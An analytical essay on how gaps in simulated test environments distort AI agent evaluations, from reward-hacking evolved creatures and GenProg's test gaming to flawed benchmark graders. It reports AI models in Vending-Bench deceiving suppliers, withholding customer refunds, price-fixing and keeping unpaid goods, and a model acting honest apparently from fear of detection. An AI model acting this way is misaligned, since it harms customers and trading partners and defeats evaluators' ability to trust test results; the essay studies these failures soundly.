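The term Tε is larger than it needs to be. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (2024) explains that the standard lemma counts the same share of misplaced probability again at every step, so the total can soon exceed 100%. At 20 steps and an ε of 10%, Tε is 200%, which sets no limit. Multiplying the chances that the desks still agree at each step, then subtracting the result from 1, gives 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%. The correction hardly matters when errors are small. At an ε of 1%, it lowers the term from 20% to 18%.

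### Value equivalence

The bound limits the error for a finished simulator and a given agent, but designers have to decide what to put into a simulator before they know exactly what the agent will do. *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2020) defines what a model has to get right for a given set of behaviours. The paper is about agents that learn a model of their surroundings and plan with it, but the definition applies to any simulator.

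A policy π is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. Its value in a state, v_π(s), is the total reward it can expect from there on, with later rewards discounted by the factor γ. The usual way to calculate these values is to start with any guess v about how good each state is and improve it by looking one step ahead. The Bellman operator B_π does this:

B_π v(s) = E[ r(s, A) + γ v(S′) ]

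The policy determines the action A, the environment determines the next state S′, and r(s, A) is the immediate reward. The new estimate for state s is the average of that reward plus the discounted current estimate for S′. Repeating this update brings any initial estimate closer and closer to the true values v_π.

A simulator has its own rewards and next-state probabilities, so it has its own Bellman operator. Grimm and colleagues call two models value equivalent with respect to a set of policies Π and a set of functions V if their operators give the same result for every policy in Π and every function in V. If a simulator is value equivalent to the real environment, and V contains the true value function of a policy in Π, the simulator must give that policy its true score, because the true values also satisfy the simulator's Bellman equation.

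In the stuck refund example, a completed refund can be rated 1, a voucher 0.5 and a refusal 0, with a discount factor of 0.9 and no immediate reward. An agent that always issues a voucher gets 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 at both the real and simulated desks. If the real payments department approves one request in five and the simulated one approves them all, an agent that always writes to the department gets 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 at the real desk and 0.9 in the simulator. The simulator is therefore value equivalent to reality if Π contains only the voucher policy, but not if Π also contains the policy of writing to the department.

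Each policy in Π adds conditions that a simulator has to satisfy, so adding policies can shrink the set of adequate simulators but never enlarge it. When all policies and all functions are included, only a perfect model of the environment is adequate.

Grimm and colleagues also calculated how fast the set can shrink. Describing an environment with ten states, three actions and known rewards takes 270 independent numbers, which give the probabilities of moving from each state to each other state under each action. If the simulator has to be right about five independent functions, a designer can still freely choose at most 250 numbers for one policy, 200 for two independent policies and 150 for three. With three policies and ten functions, the designer can't freely choose any.

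A more capable agent needs a more complete simulator only if it takes actions or reaches situations that earlier agents never did. A policy that issues a voucher to half of the customers with stuck refunds and writes to the department about the other half adds no requirement, because a simulator that is right about both pure policies is right about the mixture. The same holds for an agent that writes to the department in one situation and issues vouchers in another, provided Π already contains policies that do each of these things in those situations. One policy for each available action can be enough to cover every possible policy. An agent that combines familiar actions in new ways doesn't need a more complete simulator, as long as each action already has the right consequences in every state where the agent might take it.

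The choice of functions V also determines what the simulation can leave out. If the tester asks only whether the customer gets a definite answer, an approval and a refusal have the same value, so a simulated department can wrongly approve everything without affecting the result, as long as the real one always replies. The follow-up paper *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) describes the principle as a way to learn models that omit whatever is unrelated to the task.

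Grimm and colleagues used a random policy to gather data from small environments, then fitted models that were too limited to represent everything. They fitted one group of models to predict the next state as accurately as possible and the other to be value equivalent for chosen functions. They then computed a policy in each model and ran it in the actual environment. On two of the environments, a set of four connected rooms and a game of catching a falling object, the value-equivalent models led to better policies in every comparison, and their lead was largest when the models were most limited. Here too, an incomplete model did well because its designers knew how they would use it.

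A tester usually has one agent with one policy, but whoever builds the environment doesn't know in advance which policy it will be. The simulation therefore has to be accurate for anything the agent might plausibly do. If a more capable agent might do more things, fewer simulators are adequate for it.

### How search selects errors

Capability also affects which available actions the agent takes. An optimiser is any process that searches for high-scoring behaviour, such as evolution, reinforcement learning, or an agent that tries several routes within one run. Suppose each strategy has an independent 1% chance of looking good only because of a gap in the simulator. An optimiser that considers n strategies finds at least one such strategy with probability 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is 4.9% for 5 strategies and 95.1% for 300.

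Independence is a strong assumption, because strategies share steps. If all 300 strategies go through the payments department, they may all depend on the same invented approval, in which case the chance of finding a false success stays at 1%. Without any assumption about how the strategies are related, that chance could be anywhere from 1% to 100%. Trying more strategies raises it only to the extent that they rely on different gaps in the simulation.

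A simulator's errors can guide an agent's search only if the search gets feedback from the simulator. An agent that thinks of 300 plans and picks one by its own judgement is relying on its understanding of a real airline, not on the simulator. The errors can influence its choice once it tries a plan, sees the simulator's reply and tries another. They matter most when a developer trains the agent on thousands of simulated runs.

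Choosing the option with the highest estimated value tends to select one whose value has been overestimated, even when each estimate is right on average. Decision analysts call this the optimiser's curse, a name from Smith and Winkler's *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006). The paper's simplest case has three options that are all truly worth zero. An analyst estimates each one with a random error that is as likely to be too high as too low and has a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so whoever picks that option should expect to be disappointed by 0.85. With 100 such options, the expected disappointment would be about 2.5.

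The curse weakens as the options' true values move further apart. Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction to some of the paper's figures confirms that expected disappointment falls in this case. If one way of handling a refund is far better than the rest, a small error in the simulator is unlikely to change which one scores highest.

Suppose there are 100 methods for getting a stuck refund processed, of which 40 would work at a real airline. The simulator wrongly blocks five of those 40 and wrongly approves five of the other 60. These errors cancel out for an agent that picks a method at random, which succeeds 40% of the time in both settings. But suppose a developer tries all 100 in the simulator and has the agent always use one of the 40 that passed. The simulated success rate is then 100%, but the expected real rate is 87.5%, because only 35 of those 40 would work at the airline.

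An agent that searches during the run may lose less than this. If a real clerk refuses its request, it can try another route, as it would have done in the simulator if the simulated approval hadn't ended its search too early. Whether it recovers depends on how far the failed attempt sets it back and whether the agent can undo the attempt.

As a remedy, Smith and Winkler propose adjusting the estimates with Bayesian methods, an approach they call "disciplined skepticism". These methods combine each estimate with what the analyst knew beforehand, which pulls extreme values towards more typical ones. In the refund example, the adjustment would lower the 100% to 87.5%. But the tester can calculate that figure only because the example states how often the simulator is wrong. At a real refund desk, somebody would have to find out the error rate by comparing some of the simulated routes with the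 real ones.

### Simulation optimisation bias

Robotics has a precise counterpart. Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, write that any optimisation method will automatically exploit the imperfections of a physics simulation. They study training in many randomised versions of a simulator. Let θ be the settings of a policy, ξ a version of the simulator with particular masses, friction and so on, and J(θ, ξ) the policy's expected score in that version. Training on n randomly drawn versions maximises the average score over them, Ĵₙ(θ). The simulation optimisation bias is

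E[ max Ĵₙ(θ) ] − max E[ J(θ, ξ) ],

where both maxima are over θ. The left-hand term is the score that the best policy found in training appears to have, averaged over the possible draws of n versions. On the right is the score that the best policy really achieves across all versions.

The bias can never be negative. On any draw of n versions, the winner in training appears at least as good as the truly best policy, because otherwise it would not have won. Averaged over all draws, the truly best policy's apparent score equals its true score, so the winner's average apparent score must be at least as high as that true score.

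For example, an agent can either issue a voucher, which always scores 0.6, or write to a payments department, which scores 1 if the department approves and 0 if it refuses. The department approves in half of all versions, so writing averages 0.5 and the voucher is better. A developer who trains on a single version will see an approval half the time and conclude that writing scores 1. Otherwise the voucher wins with 0.6. The winner's apparent score therefore averages 0.8, which is 0.2 above the voucher's true score. This bias falls to 0.1 with two versions and 0.075 with three.

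Muratore and colleagues prove that the expected apparent optimum cannot rise as the number of versions grows. They cannot calculate the bias, so they estimate a related quantity, the optimality gap, which measures how far a given policy's score falls short of the best possible. Their training algorithm uses this estimate to determine when to stop. They used it to train controllers for two machines, one that balances a ball on a plate and one that balances a pendulum on a cart. The training took place entirely in randomised simulation, and the controllers worked on the real machines without further training.

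The definition compares a sample of versions with all the versions the designer might have drawn, and it counts reality as one of these. If the payments department approves every request in every version, the bias as defined is zero, even though the simulated score may be far too high. Jakobi warned designers that they might overlook this kind of constant error, and a stronger optimiser is more likely to find it.

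### Predicting the agent outside the test

There are limits to how well a tester who leaves out the payments department can predict, from watching the agent closely, what it would do if the department were there. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) proves some of these limits under assumptions that favour the tester. The agent has a world model, which is a set of causal mechanisms that link its decisions to their results, and it always chooses the best option according to that model. It is also "grounded", meaning that its beliefs about the effects of each decision are exactly right in the setting where the tester observes it.

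In Bellot and colleagues' main example, a medical AI chooses between treatments 0 and 1, and the result also depends on the patient's blood pressure. In the original setting, 40% of patients have high blood pressure. Treatment 1 helps 60% of all patients and treatment 0 helps 40%. The hospital then wants to use the AI for patients who take another drug that holds their blood pressure at the high level. Bellot and colleagues construct two world models that exactly match all the observations but make opposite predictions for these new patients.

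| | Helped by treatment 0 | Helped by treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Original setting, both models | 40% | 60% |
| New patients, model A | 20% | 80% |
| New patients, model B | 80% | 40% |

An agent with model A would choose treatment 1 for the new patients, and an agent with model B would choose treatment 0. More observation in the original setting can't distinguish the two agents, because 60% of the original patients had low blood pressure and nobody saw how those patients would respond with high blood pressure.

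Sometimes the tester can still rule out a decision. In this example, with two treatments, the agent is certain to prefer treatment 1 for the new patients if the share of treatment-1 patients who had high blood pressure and recovered, plus the share of treatment-0 patients who had high blood pressure and did not recover, exceeds 1. Here the sum is 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6, so the tester can conclude nothing. If high blood pressure had been common in the original setting and the two shares had been 0.8 and 0.7, the sum would have been 1.5 and the tester could have ruled out treatment 0. The tester can infer more from the agent's behaviour in a test that already contains more of the new situation.

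Predicting the agent's behaviour is even harder when nobody can specify what will change. Bellot and colleagues prove that if the agent learns only that some part of its surroundings now works differently, its past behaviour can't rule out any decision. An agent that moves from the simulated refund desk to a real one is close to this position. In the simulator, it always issued a voucher when a refund got stuck. It may have done so because it expects payments departments to be useless, or because this one never answered. The test runs fit both explanations, but the agent's behaviour once a real clerk starts to reply depends on which is true.

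These results cover every world model that fits the observations, including far-fetched ones, and they use only the agent's behaviour. A tester may have other evidence, such as the agent's written reasoning or knowledge of how its developer trained it. Observing the agent in several different environments or knowing the causal structure also narrows the possibilities. Prediction becomes even harder, though, when the assumptions allow the agent's beliefs to be only approximately right, or its goal to be only correlated with the one the tester sees. The p × Δ bound needs no such prediction, because it assumes the worst about everything after the first unmodelled action.

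### Capable agents that stay on the intended route

None of this proves that p rises with capability, and there are reasons to think it often falls. Weak agents leave the modelled part by accident. They call tools that don't exist, misread the policy, or forget what the customer wanted and write to the wrong department. A better agent reads the policy, uses the six tools and finishes the job. The program that returned only empty replies in τ-bench is an extreme case. It had no ability, yet in almost every run it took an unmodelled action by ignoring the customer.

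Which effect is larger probably depends on the task. If the intended route works, a capable agent has little reason to leave it, and p should fall as agents improve. If the route is blocked, a weak agent gives up or repeats itself, while a capable one looks for another way and soon reaches the edge of the simulation. A test-builder who makes tasks harder as agents improve will produce more runs in which the route is blocked, so p could rise from one version of a test to the next even if it falls on any fixed set of tasks.

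A lower p doesn't always mean a more accurate score either. The actual error is p multiplied by the average difference between simulated and real scores in the runs that contain an unmodelled action, and this difference can be well below Δ. Suppose a weak agent has a p of 10%, but nearly all its unmodelled actions would have failed at a real desk too, so the average difference is only 0.1 and its score is off by one point. A capable agent has a p of 3%, but it takes unmodelled actions when a gap in the simulation gives it a way to succeed, so the average difference is 0.9 and its score is off by 2.7 points. The bound on the error is still lower for the capable agent, at three points against ten, so a tester who knows only p should trust the capable agent's score more.

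A developer can also lower p directly by telling the agent to use only the six tools and to hand over to a human when they aren't enough. A capable agent may follow such an instruction more reliably than a weak one. The resulting score applies to the real desk only if the agent works under the same instruction there and the simulation includes the human who takes over.

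## Strategies that succeed only because something was not simulated

When a simulation leaves out, for example, a physical law, a resource limit, an opponent who reacts or a delayed consequence, it can reward actions that the real setting would prevent, charge for or punish. Researchers who evolve programs and virtual creatures, as Jakobi evolved robot controllers, ran into such gaps long before anyone tested language models as agents. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 of their stories, selected from 90 submissions for being the most striking, so it shows that these failures happen but not how often.

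### Missing physics

In one of these experiments, Cheney and colleagues evolved soft-bodied robots made of small cells. To save computing time, their simulator used longer time steps for bodies with few cells, because the researchers assumed that small bodies were more stable and needed less precision. Evolution then produced robots with only a few cells. During the long steps, the lowest cells sank into the ground before the program registered a collision, and the program pushed them out with a force that did not come from the robots' muscles. This made the robots vibrate and drift quickly across the floor. The researchers increased the damping on contact with the ground, raised the minimum body size and changed how the program calculated the time step.

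An implausibly good score is often the first sign of such a flaw. In 1997 Feldt evolved software to control the brakes on the cable that stops aircraft as they land on a carrier. He expected this to take many generations, but near-perfect solutions appeared almost at once, even for heavy bombers. He found no bug in the evolutionary algorithm, so he suspected the simulator. The evolved controllers applied a force too large for the computer to store, and the number sometimes rolled over to zero. The simulator then recorded no stress on the aircraft or the pilot and gave a perfect score.

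Fixing one error in a simulation doesn't always help. When Punch and a group of physicists searched for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, the search put all the atoms at a single point. The physicists corrected their model, but the next search's result violated a different physical law, and they gave up the collaboration.

OpenAI's hide-and-seek experiment shows how long an error can go unnoticed. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) trained two teams of agents in a simulated arena with movable boxes and ramps. Hiders score when no seeker can see them, and seekers score when they can see a hider. The seekers cannot move for the first 40% of each game. After about 25 million games, the hiders were building shelters from boxes. After another 75 million, the seekers had learned to climb in over the ramps, and 10 million games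 later the hiders were dragging the ramps to the edge of the arena and locking them in place. The researchers thought this would be the last new strategy.

After 380 million games, seekers had learned to bring a box to a locked ramp, climb onto the box and ride it across the floor to the shelter. The simulator moves an agent by applying a force to its body, whether or not it is touching the ground, so an agent that grips the box beneath it takes the box along. A person standing on a crate could not move it this way. According to Quanta Magazine, the team had predicted chasing, hiding and forts, but not "box surfing".

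Baker and colleagues did not change the physics, and the hiders learned to lock the boxes too. The flaw had been there from the first game, but the seekers began exploiting it only about 270 million games after the hiders started locking the ramps. A tester using agents from any earlier stage would probably have missed it. Robots in Habitat, an indoor simulator, exploited a similar flaw by sliding along walls.

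### Missing limits and opponents who cannot react

The hide-and-seek arena had no equivalent of a playground fence, and its design relied on the agents staying near the boxes. Packt Hub reports that when the designers set no penalty for leaving, hiders in rare cases learned to take a box and run away with it endlessly, since the simulated floor had no edge. The designers added a penalty of 10 points for going too far outside an 18-metre square, in a game that otherwise awards or deducts one point per step. In Jakobi's terms, the penalty is an implementation aspect because it has no physical counterpart. Unlike a fence, it still lets an agent leave if the gain outweighs the penalty.

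An unlimited resource in a test environment can cause trouble when using it consumes a limited one. In 1997, students at the University of Texas at Austin entered programs in a five-in-a-row tournament on an infinite board. One evolved player began winning often by placing its first mark extremely far away. Its opponents expanded their stored copies of the board to include the distant square, ran out of memory and crashed, which counted as a forfeit. In a game played on paper, an opponent would have ignored the distant mark and played on. A limit on the distance of moves would have prevented this strategy.

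In another version of OpenAI's game, three hiders had to protect 50 pieces of food from two seekers, who could not move for the first half of the game. Baker and colleagues expected the hiders to build a large fort around the food. Instead, after about 70 billion steps of training, the hiders pushed the seekers into a corner and walled them in with boxes before they could react.

The researchers then tried different penalties for hiders who went near the walls. Without any penalty, the same trick appeared after half as much training. When the penalty applied throughout the game, the trick took twice as long to appear, and the hiders pushed the seekers from a distance with a box. The trick was possible because the seekers were in the arena but could not move during the preparation phase, and none of these changes fixed that. Bringing the seekers in only after that phase would have. The trick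 is legal under the rules of this game, so the seekers' inability to move matters only to someone who wants to know how well the hiders would protect food from opponents who can walk away. Similarly, a test in a cyber range without human defenders doesn't show how well an agent would do against defenders who can respond.

### Missing costs in a simulated business

The simplest missing cost is the price of materials. Lehman and colleagues describe an evolved lens system that met every formal specification and outperformed earlier designs by a factor of two, but one of its lenses was more than 20 metres thick.

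Language-model agents encounter subtler gaps of this kind in simulations where they deal with customers and suppliers. The best-documented example comes from Andon Labs, a company that tests how well AI agents run businesses. In its *Vending-Bench 2*, an agent starts with $500 and runs a vending machine for one simulated year. It finds wholesalers, negotiates by email, stocks the machine and sets prices, which takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages. The agent is told it will be "judged solely on your bank account balance" at the end. In a multi-player version, Vending-Bench Arena, several agents run machines at the same location.

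The designers had already filled some gaps with lessons from real vending machines. The second version of the benchmark added suppliers who overcharge or deceive, late deliveries, wholesalers that go out of business, and unhappy customers who demand refunds. Under Andon Labs' rules, sales depend on factors such as the weekday, season, weather and price. A run ends early only if the agent fails to pay the machine's $2 daily fee for more than ten days in a row.

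A real operator who kept customers' money would face disputed card payments and lose regular customers. Wholesalers would stop delivering to a buyer who didn't pay, and might sue. Fixing prices with competitors is illegal in the United States under the Sherman Act. Andon Labs' rules mention none of these penalties, and any that came after the last day of the year would not affect the score anyway.

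Claude Opus 4.6 was an early example of a model using such strategies. In February 2026 it averaged about $8,000, well above Gemini 3 Pro's $5,478. Inc. reports that it offered a customer a $3.50 refund and then decided not to pay it. According to Claude World, a fan site that relays Andon Labs' findings, the model listed "Refund Avoidance" in its end-of-year review as a success that had saved hundreds of dollars. It also falsely told a supplier that it bought more than 500 units a month from that supplier alone, and got a 40% discount. In the Arena it recruited all three competitors into a price-fixing scheme. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* adds that it directed competitors to expensive suppliers and denied this months later.

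Later models behaved in similar ways. The table gives average balances from the single-player version, and conduct from either version.

| Model | Results published | Average balance | Conduct reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | $8,018 | withheld refunds, lied to suppliers, organised price-fixing |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | $11,182 | invented rival quotes, broke agreements with competitors |
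| GPT-6 Sol | September 2026 | $14,428 | kept goods it had not paid for |
| Grok 4.7 | September 2026 | $10,537 | concealed duplicate shipments from suppliers |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | $9,235 | invented price histories, misled suppliers about agreed terms |

Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (September 2026) found no collusion between those three models. For Opus 5, TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports 11 broken truces with competitors and only $8.54 in total refunds across six Arena runs. TechFeed reports that after breaking one agreement, Opus 5 kept quiet for a week while the competitor that had trusted it faced lower prices from both rivals. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs of other business simulations. The Arena fills one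 gap by including competitors that can respond, but it still has no competition authority.

Some of these strategies might make money in reality too. A real salesperson often can't check a claim about a rival's quote, and real cartels can profit until someone exposes them. Keeping unpaid goods is less likely to work, because a wholesaler would see the missing payment in its accounts. The savings from withheld refunds seem modest. If "hundreds of dollars" means $200 to $900, they come to 2% to 11% of Opus 4.6's final balance. But that balance could be wrong by more than the money gained, since a single fine or lawsuit could cost more than the business earned all year.

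The scores don't show that dishonesty is the main way to make a profit. *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found no deception by Opus 4.8, which earned much less than Opus 4.7. But Opus 4.8 also sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers, paid suppliers roughly double, and often left its machine mostly empty. Opus 5.5 did deceive suppliers, yet it earned less than Opus 5. That ranking is uncertain, because Andon Labs reports a margin of ±$2,094 on Opus 5's average over five runs.

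### The same business with real customers

Andon Labs has also run vending machines and shops with real money. By August 2025, it had installed seven machines in the offices of AI and related companies, where customers could send the agent requests on Slack, according to its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025). The first was a partnership with Anthropic at its San Francisco headquarters. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) reports that the agent there at first lost money, claimed to be a human in a blue blazer, and let the staff talk it into steep discounts.

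In December 2025, Anthropic and the Wall Street Journal put an agent in charge of a kiosk in the newspaper's offices, with a starting balance of $1,000. A second agent acted as its chief executive. PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026) describes how journalists persuaded the agent to give away a PlayStation 5, a live fish and all its stock, which ruined the business.

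In the simulation, agents took advantage of customers and suppliers. Customers in the offices, who could talk to the agent at length and in some cases enjoyed testing it, took advantage of the agent instead. Simulated customers may complain about a purchase, but they don't persuade the agent to stock games consoles and give them away. The absence of such customers may inflate the score as much as the missing penalties do. However, the office agents ran on earlier models, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the setting from that of the model.

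A larger experiment began in 2026, when Andon Labs gave an agent called Luna $100,000, a shop in San Francisco with a three-year lease, and two human employees. The rent of $7,500 a month would alone use up the initial money in just over 13 months. Resident's *When AI Runs a Store and Reality Rewrites the Rules* (2026) reports repeated over-ordering of candles, scheduling errors and missing price tags, and that Luna told callers it had ordered tea, which the shop doesn't sell. In September, Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) relayed a report that the shop had no customers and was losing money fast.

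At least one real business run by an agent has started well. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) reports strong trade at a Stockholm café in the two weeks after an agent called Mona took over. Some customers may have come out of curiosity about a café run by an AI. A fair test of the simulation would have the same model run the same kind of business in simulation and in the real world, which none of these experiments does.

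### Gaps in the environment and errors in scoring

Strategies that succeed only because something was not simulated need a different repair from strategies that cheat the scoring program, though people often group the two together. They can be told apart by imagining the same strategy run in a perfect replica of the real setting, with the scoring program unchanged. If the strategy would fail there, the simulation lacked something, and if it would still get a high score for worthless work, the measurement is wrong.

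GenProg, a system that evolves repairs for faulty programs, produced several programs that scored well only because the tests measured the wrong thing. Researchers gave it a broken sorting program and tests that checked whether the output was in order. It produced a program that always returned an empty list, which counts as sorted. In another experiment, the score depended on how closely a program's output matched the correct answers in a set of files. One candidate deleted the files, after which it and every other candidate received perfect scores. When researchers limited processor time, GenProg produced programs that slept forever and so used none. All these programs ran on real computers, so a more complete environment would not have prevented these results. The researchers had to change the scoring or forbid certain behaviour.

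In 1994 Karl Sims rewarded virtual creatures for their average speed over ten seconds, hoping they would evolve limbs or snake-like movement. Evolution produced tall, rigid bodies that fell over, and some somersaulted to travel further. The simulated physics was accurate, since tall objects do move fast when they topple. Sims had to let each creature settle before measuring its speed.

Krcah had similar trouble getting simulated creatures to jump. He first rewarded them for how high their centre of gravity got, and sometimes got tall towers that never moved. He then rewarded them for how far the block that started lowest rose above the ground. Some scores improved nearly tenfold, but when he watched the creatures, he saw that they were long poles with heavy heads that toppled over and swung their feet into the air.

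In a perfect replica of the business that Vending-Bench simulates, banks and angry customers would reduce the balance of an agent that withheld refunds, so that agent's high score comes from a gap in the environment. But inventing a quote from a rival supplier might work just as well in the replica. If the tester wants to know whether the agent can run an honest business, the bank balance is the wrong measure, however complete the simulation is.

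### What the behaviour shows about an agent

A good reply to the complaint that Vending-Bench lacks penalties is that their absence shows what an agent does when it expects none. This reply doesn't work for evolved creatures, because evolution has no expectations, and a robot that vibrates across the floor is evidence only of a flaw in the simulator. It works for language models because they can reason about consequences and leave a written record. TechRepublic reports that Opus 5 recognised at one point that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act but later moved towards similar arrangements, which is hard to explain as ignorance of the rule.

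Whether the same agent would do this in a real shop depends on what it believed about the test. If it thought the customers were real and only the penalty was missing, withholding refunds is evidence of how it would treat real customers who couldn't do anything about it. If it thought the whole business was a game, it had no reason to believe it was harming anyone, and its behaviour is weak evidence of how it would treat real customers, just as a bluff in a card game is weak evidence of how a person would. According to TechFeed, Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, argues that nobody has established that models can tell a benchmark from reality as people can tell a video game from life. This is a good reason to take the behaviour seriously, but it doesn't show what the agent believed in a particular run.

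The inference also depends on the instructions. An agent told that only its bank balance counts may behave differently from one also told to obey the law and treat customers fairly. TechFeed notes that days before Andon Labs published its findings, Anthropic had reported that Opus 5 had the lowest rate of deception among its recent models. Both results can be correct, because the two tests put the model in different circumstances.

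A strategy that succeeds because a simulation has weak penalties will work in the real setting only where the penalties are just as weak. Withholding small refunds could plausibly work, since few people would spend an afternoon pursuing $3.50, but most wholesalers would notice an unpaid delivery. To check how much the penalty matters, a tester could use suppliers who cut off buyers for unpaid invoices in half of the runs, and tell the agent about them. If the agent pays its bills only in those runs, its honesty depends on enforcement. If it keeps unpaid goods in both halves, the missing penalty was not the reason it failed to pay.

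Good behaviour can mislead for the same reason. Andon Labs' *Learnings from testing Claude Opus 4.8* (2026) calls the model more aligned than earlier ones, but also "scared of getting caught". If fear of detection kept it honest, its good behaviour in testing is weak evidence of how it would behave when detection is unlikely.

An experiment by Charles Ofria, which Lehman and colleagues recount, shows that digital organisms can evolve to behave one way where they are penalised and another way elsewhere. Ofria wanted to stop the organisms from evolving faster reproduction, so he measured each mutant in a separate test environment and deleted any that reproduced faster than their parents. The reproduction rate stayed level for a while and then began to rise again. The test environment always supplied the same inputs, and the organisms had evolved to stop reproducing when they received them.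 Ofria then gave the test environment the same random mix of inputs as the main one. Some organisms then used their faster method only part of the time, so some of them passed the test and reproduced quickly afterwards. He solved the problem by tracking reproduction rates along each line of descent and removing any organism that would have outpaced its ancestors.

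## Valid strategies that the environment does not support

An agent can also fail a test by taking an action that would have worked in the real setting, because the environment blocks the action, ignores it, or carries it out but marks the result wrong. These errors in the environment are easy to overlook because the failed run looks like that of an agent that lacks the skill.

### A permitted route that the grader did not expect

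In one τ²-bench task, a distressed customer wants to move a flight booked on a basic economy ticket. The airline doesn't allow changes to such tickets, so the benchmark expects the agent to refuse. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5*, published in November 2025, reports that the model found a loophole. The policy lets any passenger change cabin as long as the flights stay the same, and it allows flight changes in the higher cabins. The model's solution was to upgrade the ticket first, at extra cost to the customer, and then move the flights.

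The environment modelled both steps, so the failing mark came from a gap in the scoring. Anthropic's system card, a technical report on the model, describes a second route where the model cancelled the booking and made a new one, reasoning that this was not a "modification".

Whether these strategies are valid is debatable. The announcement calls the upgrade legitimate, but the system card says the policy was designed to prevent that outcome and that the model followed the letter of the policy rather than its spirit. A real airline might welcome the higher fare, or it might object to a clerk who helped customers upgrade, change flights and then downgrade again. When Anthropic reworded the policy to rule out every way of modifying the booking, the model stopped using the loopholes. This suggests that the original failures came more from an ambiguous rule than from unwillingness to follow rules.

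Anthropic also produced a corrected version of the airline tasks, which deals with the loopholes and with other faults in set-up and grading.

| Model | Original tasks | Corrected tasks | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 70.1% | 87.8% | 17.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70.0% | 77.4% | 7.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 63.0% | 77.9% | 14.9 |

Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 looked equally good on the original tasks but are ten points apart on the corrected ones, where Sonnet 4.5's seven-point lead over Opus 4.1 also disappears. These results call for some caution because Anthropic was correcting a test of its own models, although it submitted the fixes to the benchmark's developers. Anthropic advises against using the airline section to compare models or to measure how well they follow policy.

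The original τ-bench has similar problems. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) found faults in 25 of the benchmark's 50 airline tasks. The answer key contradicted the policy in nine tasks, the instructions were ambiguous in eight, and the other eight had database or grading errors. In one task, for example, the tool for upgrading a cabin changed only the price.

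Kirgis and colleagues tested 13 models and estimated how often each would pass a task five times out of five. The average rose from 20.8% to 40.0% when they left out the faulty tasks, which implies an average of 1.6% on the tasks they removed. A large rise was likely because they had begun their search for faulty tasks with those that agents almost never passed, and removing such tasks raises the average whether or not they are faulty. The researchers also checked each task by hand, which is better evidence that the tasks were faulty.

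### Silent failures

A faulty environment can also return a wrong answer that looks normal. Voroshilov (2026), in *Intent Drift at SME Scale*, tested whether an agent would email people it had no right to contact. The sandbox simulates a Hong Kong asset management firm with 415 invented contact records. The agent had to email quarterly results to existing clients who qualified as professional investors and had agreed to receive marketing. Scripted messages from a manager then pressed it to reach more people.

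During pilot runs, the sandbox silently returned wrong results in four ways.

| Fault | What the agent received | Likely effect on the test |
|---|---|---|
| The search did not recognise the form of a query | An empty list | The agent concludes that nobody qualifies |
| The search ignored misspelled field names | The entire database | The agent seems to have chosen a wider audience |
| Every portfolio had the same figures | Plausible but wrong numbers | The agent can't notice its own mistakes |
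| The most compliant records came first, and a wide search returned only 50 | Mostly people it was allowed to contact | The agent looks law-abiding whatever it intended |

Voroshilov invalidated six pilot runs and discarded 45 more. The most serious fault was the order of the records, which put the people the agent was not allowed to contact out of its reach. Voroshilov found this fault by looking for ways the sandbox might be protecting the agent, not through a failing test. In the repaired sandbox, an agent whose instructions left out the eligibility rules wrote to ineligible people in 13 of 15 runs. With the records in their old order, those runs would probably have shown no such messages.

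A script of fifteen checks now tests every correction before any run. Voroshilov also found silent errors in the analysis. One summary table omitted a type of violation, so a breach that occurred in 17 of 20 runs appeared as zeros. Voroshilov has a commercial interest in advising firms on AI governance, but that is little reason to doubt the admission of faults in the study's own equipment.

Silent failures do more damage than error messages because neither the agent nor the tester knows that anything went wrong. Suppose the search tool at the simulated refund desk accepts only booking numbers, while the real one also accepts email addresses, and the agent searches by email address. If the tool replies that it doesn't support this, the agent can ask the customer for the booking number and continue. If the tool returns an empty list, the agent tells the customer that no booking exists, and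 the run fails. The transcript looks the same as it would if the customer had given the wrong address.

A silent failure also makes the unmodelled-action rate, p, look lower than it is. Suppose 70 of the 100 runs pass and all 20 email searches are among the failures. The true success rate is then between 70% and 90%, but a tester who doesn't know that the environment didn't support those searches will record p as zero and report 70% instead of that range.

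### Correct code that the tests reject

Coding benchmarks run real code but usually leave out the people who would review it. SWE-bench Verified has 500 problems taken from GitHub. The agent sees a bug report and the code as it was before the fix. It passes if its own fix satisfies hidden tests, some of which the project's programmers wrote for their own solution. If a correct fix uses a different function name, a maintainer could accept it or ask for a small change, but a hidden test that relies on the original name will fail.

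OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 SWE-bench Verified problems, each reviewed by at least six experienced engineers. The audit found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the problems, the tests required details of one particular solution, such as a function called get_annotation that the problem description never mentioned. In 18.8%, the tests checked for features the description didn't request. For example, one description covered a single fault, but its tests covered three. These flaws remained even though three experts had independently reviewed each problem before OpenAI released the set in 2024.

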